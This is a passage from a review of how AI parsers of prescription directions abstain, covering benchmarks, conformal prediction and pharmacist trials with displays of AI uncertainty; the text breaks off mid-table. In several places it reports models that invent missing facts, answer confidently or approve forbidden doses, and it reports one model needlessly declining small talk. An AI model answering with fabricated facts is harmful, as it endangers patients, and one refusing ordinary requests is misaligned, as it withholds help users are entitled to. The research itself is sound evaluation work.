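The fact sheet raised accuracy for all eight models but made six of them worse at noticing missing information. GPT-5.4-mini recognized 14 ambiguous questions, down from 29, and approved seven more forbidden doses. A model that has just read "2 caplets every 6 hours" may be more likely to answer and overlook that the user never gave a time. This matters for pharmacy software because a product description improved the chat models' directions in Amazon's experiment, where they could not decline. If they could, the same description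 might make them decline less often.

The two additions worked better together than alone for the GPT models. Compared with the standard prompt, both models approved fewer forbidden doses and recognized about as many ambiguous questions, and GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose. Results varied more across all eight models, five of which recognized fewer ambiguous questions.

Other researchers have found the same trade-off. In psychiatric cases, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found that prompting replaced premature diagnoses with needless abstentions and did not improve the models' judgment of when to decide. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) intervened more directly, by shifting models' internal activity toward abstaining. Abstention rose to 88–98% on questions without a reliable answer, but also to 64–90% on small talk, where one model responded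 to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no previous conversation or context.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested models on a clinical transcript that did not contain the answer and found that whether they abstained depended on the exact phrasing of the prompt. A pharmacy would need to test the final prompt and retest it after every edit.

### Rules that abstain and are still wrong

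DoseBench includes a rule-based checker for comparison. It uses hand-written patterns to extract the medicine, dose and timing from each question, then applies the limits on the label. It could process only 38 questions (16.5%), mostly because it could not extract the timing from the rest. It answered 13 of those 38 correctly (34.2%).

Low coverage did not come with high accuracy here, although it did for RxSig. One likely reason is that the checker tests the label's recommended dose whenever it has one, even if the user proposes a larger dose, so it could approve a dose the user didn't ask about. The rules were also a quick baseline for conversational text, so the result is weak evidence against rules in general. It does show that software can decline five in six inputs and still misread most of the rest.

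### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It does not need calibrated probabilities. It needs a sample of inputs with known answers that played no part in training. For prescription directions and a target of 90%, it could work like this:

1. Take 19 directions whose correct readings are known.
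2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the parser gave to the correct reading. The score is near 0 if the parser favored that reading and near 1 if it considered it unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new direction, keep every reading whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every reading with a probability of at least 0.30.
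5. Give the interpretation if exactly one reading remains. Otherwise abstain.

The probabilities in these examples are invented:

| Direction | Parser's probabilities | Readings kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 1 tablet by mouth daily" | One a day 0.97 | One | Interpret |
| "Take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day" | 50 mg 0.58; 25 mg 0.40 | Two | Abstain |
| An unfamiliar abbreviation | Four readings, none above 0.28 | None | Abstain |

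When the set contains two readings, the software can show both, so a technician immediately sees that 50 mg could be either the dose or the strength of the tablet.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct reading at least 90% of the time, on average over new directions and over the choice of the 19 sampled directions, if the old and new directions are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that the new directions must come from the same mix as the sample, so that any order of the old and new ones would have been equally likely. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the correct reading "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of directions that the software interprets.

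With a hit rate of 90%, more than 10% of the interpretations can be wrong, because the software interprets a direction only when its set contains a single reading. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 sets contain a single reading and that 100 sets miss the correct one. If all the misses are among the single readings, the selective risk is 100/600, or about 17%. Most of the misses may well be in this group, since sets with several readings have more chances to include the right one.

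A strict target also needs more data. A hit rate of 99.5% requires a sample of at least 199 directions, and with exactly 199, the threshold is the worst score among them.

### Rare drugs and new prescribers

Because the guarantee is an average, it can hold while the method fails completely on a rare drug. If that drug accounts for 0.5% of directions, the sets could miss the correct reading every time and lower the overall hit rate by only half a percentage point. The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each group. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which separate thresholds kept the hit rate up across demographic groups. But a 99.5% target would require 199 checked directions for every drug, and a pharmacy will not have that many for rare drugs.

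A new prescriber breaks the condition, as with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. The hit rate can then fall far below its target, as it has on hospital data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that hit rates fell to between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%, when models for predicting kidney disease were moved to a different hospital population. One model still gave a single answer for every patient, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports hit rates from 12% to 100% after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, although they had been close to the 90% target on earlier data.

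The guarantee can also fail when the directions stay the same but the software changes. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) chose the thresholds for eight language models, then varied the models' temperature, which controls randomness, and numerical precision. Tests that kept these settings fixed could substantially overstate the hit rate after such a change. A pharmacy that rents a model from a vendor may not know when the settings change.

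A falling hit rate is easy to detect if someone keeps checking a random sample. Contradictory directions such as "twice a day once daily" are harder to include in that sample. Their correct reading is unknown until the prescriber supplies it, so they can be added only after someone calls the prescriber.

### A limit on errors instead of misses

Some versions of the method limit the share of errors among accepted outputs, which is closer to what a pharmacy needs. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) tried this on facts that GPT-4.1 extracted from 1,000 American drug labels. They scored each fact by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then used half of the data to find the lowest cut-off that kept errors within the limit.

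GPT-4.1 got 2.3% of the facts wrong. With an error limit of 3% or more, the method accepted essentially all the facts. With a limit of 1%, it rejected them all, because no single cut-off could isolate a group of facts with so few errors. With a limit of 5% and a separate cut-off for each section of the label, it accepted every fact about adverse reactions but rejected 59.8% of those about drug interactions and 100% of those about use in children.

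The results were worse on free-text radiology reports, which resemble prescribers' writing more than official labels do. GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on the labels but overconfident on the reports. With the error limit set at 10%, the method rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's findings, but 12.4% of those it accepted were wrong. Llama-4-Maverick also exceeded the limit, with an error rate of 13%. The guaranteed limit may have failed to hold because the rule for choosing the cut-off makes no allowance for chance variation in the sample.

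The geometric mean can also hide uncertainty about a single important word. Suppose a model writes "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly" and gives every word a probability of 100% except "weekly", which it gives 50%. If each word is one token, the score for the whole direction is 0.5^(1/7), or about 0.91, even though an error in that word could kill the patient. Scoring the dose and frequency separately, or using the lowest probability in the direction, would avoid this.

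### Exam questions with a missing fact

MedAbstain tests whether models detect when a medical question can no longer be answered. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, started with about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and AMBOSS. They made four versions of each: the original, the original with an option to abstain, a version without its most important fact, and a version with both changes. They used GPT-4.1-mini to choose which fact to remove.

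On the AMBOSS questions, neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-4o ever chose to abstain. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 76.4% of the original questions correctly. When a fact was missing and the model could abstain, it answered 59.6% correctly and guessed wrong on the other two in five or so. This was partly due to the prompt, which stated that one option was correct and asked for the models' "best effort". Some of the figures are also doubtful, since in one set of results GPT-4o-mini's scores are identical to four decimal places whether or not the fact was missing.

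A small human check supports the general finding. Annotators reviewed 49 altered questions given to Qwen models and judged that a clinician would have declined to answer 38 of them. The models declined seven questions, including five of those 38 (13%).

MedAbstain also applied conformal prediction, with a target that 90% of the answer sets include the correct option, but sets can meet that target and still be too large to be useful. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 was right on 82.4% of the original AMBOSS questions, but its sets contained an average of 5.1 options, apparently out of 5.7. Overconfidence is the probable cause. If a model gives nearly all the probability to its chosen answer and is wrong more than 10% of the time, the threshold has to be low enough to include options with almost no probability, so the sets include nearly every option. Software that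 answered only when the set contained a single option would almost never answer.

In the Utah heart-failure study, by contrast, GPT-4o usually left the dose blank when the direction didn't state one. Models seem more likely to abstain when they can leave a field blank in a data-extraction task than when they can choose an extra option in an exam. This is a good reason to test a parser on directions before assuming it will behave as it does on an exam.

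*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and on a medical dataset called MediQ the models recognized almost none of the unanswerable questions.

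Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included statements of uncertainty, but they still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. A pharmacy could search the reasoning text for such statements, but in testing this also flagged more answerable questions. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless abstentions, which was a better result than DoseBench's checklist produced. The scores are approximate because a small language model classified the responses as abstentions or answers, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

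### Models from 2026

Newer models notice missing information more often. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-4o did best among a group of older models but chose "insufficient information" in only 38.2% of the cases where the correct answer was unavailable. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The four models chose a wrong answer in 6% to 20% of cases when either the correct option or the patient's details were removed from 100 MedQA questions. The prompt reminded them that they could decline, so these rates are probably close to their best. The same models answered 92% to 96% of the intact questions correctly, so lack of medical knowledge does not explain the failures.

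Such tests can also count good answers as failures. When the researcher removed the context from shorter questions in another exam, the test marked the four models as failing in 86% to 92% of cases, because most of the questions could be answered without it.

Free-text answers are harder to grade. Afrasyab cut off the second half of users' last messages in 50 medical conversations and asked language models to judge whether each reply acknowledged the gap. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three models rated 30% of them overconfident. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. A vendor's claim that its model admits uncertainty is therefore worth little unless pharmacists have graded a sample of its outputs.

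Stated confidence has improved as well, at least in the best models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and 0.06 if given with 25%, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing.

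Within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning effort mostly improved the score, from 0.141 at the lowest setting to 0.117 and 0.121 at the higher ones. This is another reason to think that DoseBench underrates GPT-5.6-terra. The questions behind these scores were about mathematics, physical scenes, words in famous books and unknowable facts such as the color of a particular kiosk. A model can more easily recognize that a kiosk's color is unknowable than that a dosing question lacks a time, so the scores may overstate how well the models would do on dosing questions.

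Not every model now errs toward answering. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on simulated medical records. The model was right in 93.3% of tasks that called for no action, but in 77.3% of those that called for one.

### A threshold outside the model

Developers can also train a model to abstain, but the pharmacy then has little control over how often the model abstains. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with training the model only to answer correctly and withholding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold.

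To make the comparison fair, they measured selective risk at equal coverage and split it into parts. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything and c the coverage. Let A be the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. Let D be the share of withheld answers that would originally have been wrong. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

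Suppose a model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions and withholds 200 answers, 150 of which would have been wrong. With no extra training, A is 0 and the risk is 0.375 − 0.1875, or 18.75%, because 150 of the 800 remaining answers are wrong. If training also corrects a net 40 answers, A is 40/800, or 0.05, and the risk falls to 13.75%.

When Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a leading method of training models to abstain, its advantage over a good threshold came almost entirely from A: it answered better but was no better at choosing which answers to withhold. About 84% of the answers it withheld would originally have been wrong. The figure was 59% for a threshold on token probability and 85% for one on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Repeating a question therefore helps rank answers by risk, even though unanimous answers can be wrong.

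The best version of the threshold method used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. At equal coverage, its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and 8 to 9 points lower than those of two other training methods. The test used fairly small models and trivia questions, and even the best version got about a quarter of its answers wrong.

The adjustable threshold would still be more useful to a pharmacy, which could set and change the threshold for each medicine without retraining the model. TruthRL's coverage, the share of questions it answers, hardly changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

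Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse, especially in the Llama model. The probe mostly kept its ability to detect errors because the researchers refitted it after training. A pharmacy that trains a model on its own directions would also have to refit the probe, using a fresh set of checked outputs. It would need access to the model's internal state, which companies that rent out their models usually don't provide. With a rented model, the nearest substitute is repeated sampling, which requires several calls for each direction.

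## Pharmacists shown an AI's uncertainty

A confidence score helps only if the person who sees it responds well. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tested how pharmacists respond, but in a visual task without reading directions, so the results apply to directions only by analogy. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image of the prescribed product, then accepted or rejected the bottle.

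Four papers report only two experiments. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions and speed of 30 pharmacists in a randomized crossover trial from 2023. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the same pharmacists trusted the AI, and *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports where they looked. The trial's registration, copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice with Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, lists a single group of 30, so these three papers are not independent replications. The second experiment, reported in *Effects of AI Assistance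 Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), involved 50 other pharmacists.

### Two ways to show the advice

In the 2023 trial, each pharmacist made 100 checks with AI advice and 100 without, with the order of the two blocks randomized. Half of the pharmacists saw the advice as four boxes, one each for the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line. Four green checks meant "accept", and any red cross meant "reject". The other half saw the same boxes plus a histogram of the AI's probabilities. *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) describes the focus groups behind the design, in which pharmacists asked to see the probabilities.

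The AI normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. At that rate, it would make only one or two mistakes in 100 checks, so the researchers picked extra examples of its errors until it identified only 79 in 100 correctly. Its advice was right 82 times in 100, because in three checks the bottle held the wrong pill and the AI mistook it for a different wrong pill, so "reject" was still correct.

The histogram comes from running the same network on the same photograph many times:

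1. The network contains a dropout layer, which randomly switches off some of its connections on each run.
2. The software runs the network 50 times. Because different connections are missing each time, each run gives a slightly different probability for every product the network knows.
3. The software averages the 50 results. The product with the highest average becomes the AI's identification.
4. The histogram displays the 50 probabilities for that product.

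If every run gives the product a probability above 95%, the pharmacist sees one tall green bar. If 20 runs give it 90%, 15 give it 50% and 15 give it 10%, the average is 54% and the pharmacist sees low bars in several colors. The spread across runs measures the same kind of disagreement as the ensemble in Posos's scoring model. It has the same weakness that DoseBench found in repeated answers from language models, because all 50 runs can agree on the wrong pill.

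The papers differ on what the bars represent. Kim, Marshall and colleagues describe them as probabilities for the product the AI identifies, while Tsai and colleagues describe them as the chance that this product matches the prescription. The two differ when the AI assigns a high probability to a pill other than the one prescribed, and some pharmacists may have been unsure which one they were seeing.

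### What the pharmacists decided

The table gives the share of correct decisions. In the unaided block there was no advice, so the same two figures appear twice.

| Pill in the bottle and AI's advice | Checks per pharmacist | Unaided | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pill, "accept" | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pill, "reject" | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
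| Right pill, "reject" | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pill, "accept" | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Plain advice gave the highest overall accuracy, but Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram, mainly because it "acted as a safeguard" when the AI advised accepting the wrong pill. This is the most dangerous case, and the gain from 76.7% to 83.3% looks useful.

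But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. With 15 pharmacists per display, that makes 25 correct decisions out of 30 for one display and 23 out of 30 for the other. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in four (Fisher's exact test, P ≈ 0.75), and the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 14 percentage points to an advantage of 27. Even that range is too narrow, because all the decisions were about the same two photographs.

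The histogram also gave no warning on those two bottles. Kim, Marshall and colleagues say that it showed high certainty, as it did when the AI correctly advised accepting a bottle. If the histogram protected anyone, it must have done so by making pharmacists warier in general. The trial doesn't establish that the histogram protects against errors the AI makes with high certainty.

### Results with more decisions behind them

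Each of the other combinations includes hundreds of decisions. When the AI correctly advised rejecting the wrong pill, pharmacists with plain advice accepted 27 of 330 bottles, and those with the histogram accepted 13. Without advice, pharmacists accepted 135 of 720, or nearly one in five. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. Both displays seem to help a lot, although the photographs were different in the block without advice.

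The histogram's advantage over plain advice here is 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 7.9 if all decisions are independent. This is better evidence than the two-bottle comparison, but each display had only 15 pharmacists, so a few unusually careful ones could account for much of the advantage.

It is also unclear whether showing uncertainty made the difference. The histogram was wide and multicolored in 16 of these 22 checks, but solid green whenever the AI correctly advised accepting. A colorful histogram was therefore a second warning in addition to the red cross. One pharmacist told the researchers, "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down." A simple warning light might have had the same effect, but the trial did not test one.

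The displays differed most clearly when the AI correctly advised accepting the right pill. Pharmacists shown plain advice wrongly rejected 7 of 900 bottles, while those shown the histogram rejected 53. That is about the unaided rate, so the histogram group gained nothing from the AI's correct approvals, even though every histogram showed high certainty. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists aware that the AI could be wrong. A few pharmacists may instead have misread it. The group may also have been stricter to begin with, which readers can't check because the published unaided results combine the two groups.

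When the AI wrongly advised rejecting the right pill, both groups did worse than pharmacists working alone. They rejected 45 of 240 bottles with plain advice and 33 with the histogram. At the unaided rate, they would have rejected about 13. This is the trial's best evidence of automation bias. The lower count with the histogram also contradicts the paper's statement that the histogram made pharmacists more likely to reject a bottle whatever the AI advised, though the difference between 45 and 33 could be chance.

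### Wrong pills against needless rejections

Adding up the errors explains how the display with lower accuracy could still be safer:

| Error | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill accepted (of 360) | 34 | 18 |
| Right pill rejected (of 1,140) | 52 | 86 |

The histogram group accepted 16 fewer wrong pills and made 34 more needless rejections. Overall accuracy counts these errors equally, but a needless rejection only means another look at the bottle. By the rule used to weigh parsers' errors, showing the histogram is better if stopping one wrong pill is worth more than about two extra looks.

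The number of needless rejections for each wrong pill stopped depends on how common wrong pills are. In the trial, 24% of bottles held the wrong pill. If only one bottle in 100 did, the AI's advice were always right, and pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, then over 10,000 bottles, showing the histogram would stop about four more wrong pills and cause about 500 more needless rejections. That is roughly 120 needless rejections for each wrong pill stopped, which would still be worthwhile if one error is as bad as 200 reviews, but not by much. Pharmacists who rarely saw a wrong pill would probably reject fewer bottles, and they might also catch fewer errors.

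### Speed

Pharmacists shown the histogram were faster than those given plain advice, whether the AI advised accepting or rejecting and whether it was right or wrong. Assuming the paper lists the times in the same order as its chart, they took 4.8 seconds instead of 5.1 when the AI correctly advised accepting, 5.4 instead of 6.3 when it correctly advised rejecting, 5.8 instead of 7.7 on the two bottles it wrongly approved, and 7.6 instead of 9.3 when it wrongly advised rejecting. They were also faster than unaided pharmacists except in that last case, while pharmacists given plain advice were never faster than unaided ones.

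The histogram group decided faster despite having more to look at, which is surprising. The makeup of the groups may explain some of this. The histogram group was seven years younger on average (36 against 43), and only one of its members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. Random assignment often leaves differences of this size when each group has only 15 people.

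### Trust

During the block with advice, the software told pharmacists after each check whether they had decided correctly. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. By the end, those who had seen the histogram trusted the AI more (P = 0.04), but Kim, Marshall and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, P would be about 0.07. Average trust over the whole block was 77 with the histogram and 70 without, not a significant difference.

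Trust should rise when the AI is reliable and fall when it isn't, so changes in trust from one check to the next are more informative than its overall level. The histogram group's trust rose more after the AI correctly approved a bottle and fell more after it wrongly approved one. The larger fall makes sense because the AI had appeared certain when it made the mistake.

When the AI correctly advised rejecting a wrong pill, pharmacists' trust in it rose if they saw plain advice but fell if they saw the histogram, probably because most of the histograms looked uncertain. Pharmacists apparently trusted the AI less when it displayed uncertainty, even though its advice was right and the software had just confirmed this. A parser that flagged many directions it had read correctly might lose its users' trust in the same way.

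The AI's mistakes also changed pharmacists' trust more than its successes did, whichever display they used. One participant was more forgiving of false alarms and thought the AI should be "a cautionary tool".

### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used the pharmacists' webcams to record fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one area.

| | Unaided | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
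|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the reference image | 74.4% | 45.6% | 33.7% |
| First look at the AI's boxes | – | 41.7% | 41.8% |
| Last look at the filled bottle | 66.4% | 47.7% | 24.4% |
| Last look at the AI's boxes | – | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Last look at the histogram | – | – | 50.6% |
| Median time on the filled bottle | 0.80 s | 0.80 s | 0.92 s |

In about four checks out of ten, the pharmacists read the AI's boxes before they looked at either image, so they knew its answer before they began their own inspection. Pharmacists shown the histogram ended half of their checks looking at it instead of at the pills. But they also looked at the filled bottle for longer and more often (5.1 fixations per check, against 4.3 with plain advice).

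The researchers reach opposite conclusions from the same 30 people. Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looks as a mental burden and favor the plain boxes. Lester and colleagues favor the histogram because its users caught more wrong pills. Lester's view seems better supported, since a pharmacist should look harder at the pills when the AI is unsure. Bad advice also lengthened the median look at the filled bottle from 0.81 to 1.30 seconds, so pharmacists did not simply follow it.

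The longer looks are hard to reconcile with the faster decisions. But the fixations account for only about two of the roughly five seconds a check took, so they don't fully show how pharmacists spent that time.

### Advice before or after the decision

If pharmacists tend to start from the AI's answer, an obvious remedy is to hide it until they have given their own. The 2026 study tested this, and its registration excluded anyone who had taken part in the team's earlier experiments. The registration lists 68 participants, and the published analysis covers 50.

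Each pharmacist completed three blocks of 100 checks. One had no advice, one showed the boxes from the start, and one showed nothing unless the pharmacist's decision conflicted with the AI's. In that case, the pharmacist saw a message about the disagreement and was asked to confirm or change the answer. The AI was again right about 79% of the pills.

The timing of the advice made little difference to how much trust changed overall. The average change after a check was 6.1 points when advice appeared from the start and 5.6 when it came afterward (P = 0.06). Kim, Rowell and colleagues then split the late-advice checks by whether there was an interruption, and found average changes of 15.8 points with one and 2.8 without. They treat this comparison as exploratory, and it is weak evidence about timing because the AI's errors were concentrated in the interruptions. By their counts, the AI was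 wrong in 837 of the 1,031 interruptions but in only 51 of the 3,743 checks without one, so trust would have changed more after the interruptions in any case.

Those counts depend heavily on the AI's lowered accuracy. Only 194 interruptions, about one in five, caught a pharmacist's mistake. If the AI were right 98.5% of the time and one pill in 100 were wrong, the same behavior would produce about 35 useful interruptions and 14 false ones per 1,000 bottles. Pharmacists might accept that far more readily.

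The paper seems to have swapped the labels for the AI's two kinds of error, which casts doubt on its finding about them. It reports that trust fell most, by 18 points, when the AI interrupted to reject the right pill, compared with 16 points when the same bad advice was visible from the start. Wrong rejections made up 16 of every 100 checks, or 800 for 50 pharmacists, but the finding is based on only 76 checks with early advice and 90 with late advice. The paper lists about 800 checks under the opposite error. Pharmacists' first answers were right in 76% of the smaller set and 96% of the larger one, which also suggests that the smaller set contained the wrong pills, since these are harder to judge. If so, the 18-point drop in trust followed interruptions that urged pharmacists to accept the wrong pill.

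None of this shows which timing leads to better decisions. Another copy of the registration, at Syfrah, lists accuracy and reaction time among the main outcomes. According to that copy, the team posted results in November 2025, but the article's analysis is limited to trust. Earlier studies it cites had conflicting results. Physicians in one made better diagnoses when advice came after their own judgment, while veterinary radiologists in another did better when it came first, partly because they rarely revised a judgment they had already made.

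### What a display for directions could borrow

The four boxes are probably more useful for directions than the histogram. They split the AI's judgment into parts that a person can check separately, and directions also divide naturally into dose, route and frequency. For "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day", the software could mark only the dose and print "25 mg or 50 mg?" beside it. A histogram would show that something was in doubt, but not which word. One pharmacist in the Michigan trial thought the histogram would be "a little bit too much" for people uncomfortable with statistics.

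The green checks are a worse example to follow. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of separate stretches of generated text, warns that readers may assume somebody has verified whatever is unmarked. It advises against designs that give this impression, and a green check gives it more strongly than plain text does. The danger is greatest when a model repeats the same mistake with full confidence, as the AI did on the two wrongly approved bottles. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, only two of which tested showing clinicians the AI's certainty. It found one relevant success, in which the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI reported high certainty.

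A broader review is more encouraging but no more decisive. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 found that the format mattered. Some formats added mental effort or encouraged too much reliance on the AI.

The tasks also differ. In Michigan, the right answer was always on the screen, so a pharmacist who doubted the AI could check by looking again. That works for an odd abbreviation or a bracketed dose, but not for "twice a day once daily", which contradicts itself. A mark on that direction should show the technician what the conflict is and that someone has to call the prescriber. Otherwise the technician may take longer and still only guess.

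### What needs its own trial

The Michigan AI never withheld its advice because it was unsure, so the experiments provide no evidence on abstention. A trial with prescription directions should compare a plain suggestion, a suggestion with the doubtful component marked, and an empty field. The empty field might work best. In a keynote reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School said that uncertain AI advice had made radiologists perform worse. He proposed that AI handle the cases it is confident about, and that clinicians take the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure themselves.

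The trial would need to show each participant many more confident errors than the two in Michigan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 77% and 83%, it would need about 560 decisions on these errors per display. That would take 280 participants per display if each saw two errors, or at least 56 if each saw ten, and more if people differ widely in how careful they are.

The participants should include technicians, who see a suggested direction first, and the researchers should publish each group's unaided results separately. They should also not give participants feedback after each decision. Pharmacists in the Michigan study learned from such feedback within an hour how often the AI was wrong, which staff in a working pharmacy may take months to discover.

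## Human review in working pharmacies

When software abstains on a direction or misreads it, the outcome depends on the people who handle the prescription next. In the Michigan experiments, pharmacists without AI advice accepted nearly a fifth of the wrong pills, but about a quarter of the bottles they saw held the wrong pill. Errors are much rarer in a working pharmacy, and nobody knows the right answers in advance, so missed errors are harder to count.

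### Errors that leave the pharmacy

In the United States, Flynn and colleagues found an error rate of 1.6%, or about four errors a day in a pharmacy filling 250 prescriptions, according to *Impact of Dispensing Services in an Independent Community Pharmacy*. Of these errors, 6.5% were clinically significant, or about one prescription in 1,000. The errors include wrong medicines, strengths and quantities, so the rate of errors in directions alone is lower.

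Um and colleagues also found an error rate of 1.6% in a 2024 meta-analysis of 62 studies worldwide, but the rates in individual studies ranged from 0 to 33%. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* attributes the spread mainly to differences in denominator. Most researchers counted errors per item or order, but some counted them per dose or per patient. A patient who takes ten medicines has ten chances of an error, so the rate per patient is higher. *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, a review of international research, describes the same problem and lists 18 studies that specified no denominator.

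Community pharmacies in England and Wales reported far fewer errors, with four dispensing errors and 22 near misses per 10,000 items. The American rate is 40 times as high, but differences in how people looked for errors probably explain much of the gap. *Systematic review of the health and societal effects of medication organisation devices* gives an example from research on boxes that sort a patient's tablets by day and time. Researchers who watched staff fill the boxes found errors in 44.7% of them, while staff reported errors in 5.7%. The researchers used a stricter definition of error, and people may also make more mistakes when someone is watching.

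### What near misses can show

The English and Welsh figures imply that staff caught 22 of 26 errors, or 85%. This is probably too high, because staff know about every error they correct but learn of a missed one only if a patient or prescriber reports it or a later check finds it. However, staff also leave some near misses unrecorded, which lowers the estimate.

Let E be the number of errors staff or software make, d the share that pharmacists catch, and k the share of those catches that someone records. Then

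recorded near misses = E × d × k

errors reaching patients = E × (1 − d)

As with Amazon's MEDIC, the first number can fall because staff make fewer errors, pharmacists catch fewer, or staff record fewer of the errors they catch. A rise is just as hard to interpret. *Medication Dispensing by Pharmacy Technicians Improves Efficiency and Patient Safety* describes a Danish hospital ward where reports of medication errors increased from 2019 to 2020. Staff attributed the increase both to more attention to reporting and to a presumed increase in errors. Reports then tended to fall after pharmacy technicians took over dispensing from nurses in 2021. The technicians may have made fewer errors, because nurses had faced about seven times as many interruptions, but less reporting would produce the same trend.

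A pharmacy can estimate d, the first pharmacist's catch rate, directly by having a second pharmacist check a random sample of the original entries without seeing the first pharmacist's corrections. If the second pharmacist finds 20 errors and the first had caught 15 of them, d is about 75%. If the first pharmacist caught 18 errors in the sample altogether, the estimated total is 18/0.75, or 24, so about six got past the first check. This assumes that the two pharmacists miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, the real catch rate is lower than the estimate.

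### Working conditions

Pharmacy staff often blame their surroundings for errors. In the research collected in *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, they describe disordered shelves and customers who interrupt them at the workbench. One locum pharmacist spoke of "leaping around, grabbing things off the shelf" when working fast.

In the review of medicine boxes, error rates rose with the time staff spent filling them (r = 0.342). The review also links interruptions to higher error rates, but gives the correlation as negative (r = −0.337), which would mean the opposite. Neither figure shows how much a pharmacist's catch rate drops for every extra hundred directions checked in a shift, which a pharmacy would need to know to decide how much its software should escalate.

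### Right and wrong alerts in a prescribing experiment

Software can also change how carefully people check. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this with 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree. Each student prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient and either two or seven safe ones.

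For three patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned about a safe one instead. The students were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe medicine | Students withheld the safe medicine |
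|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
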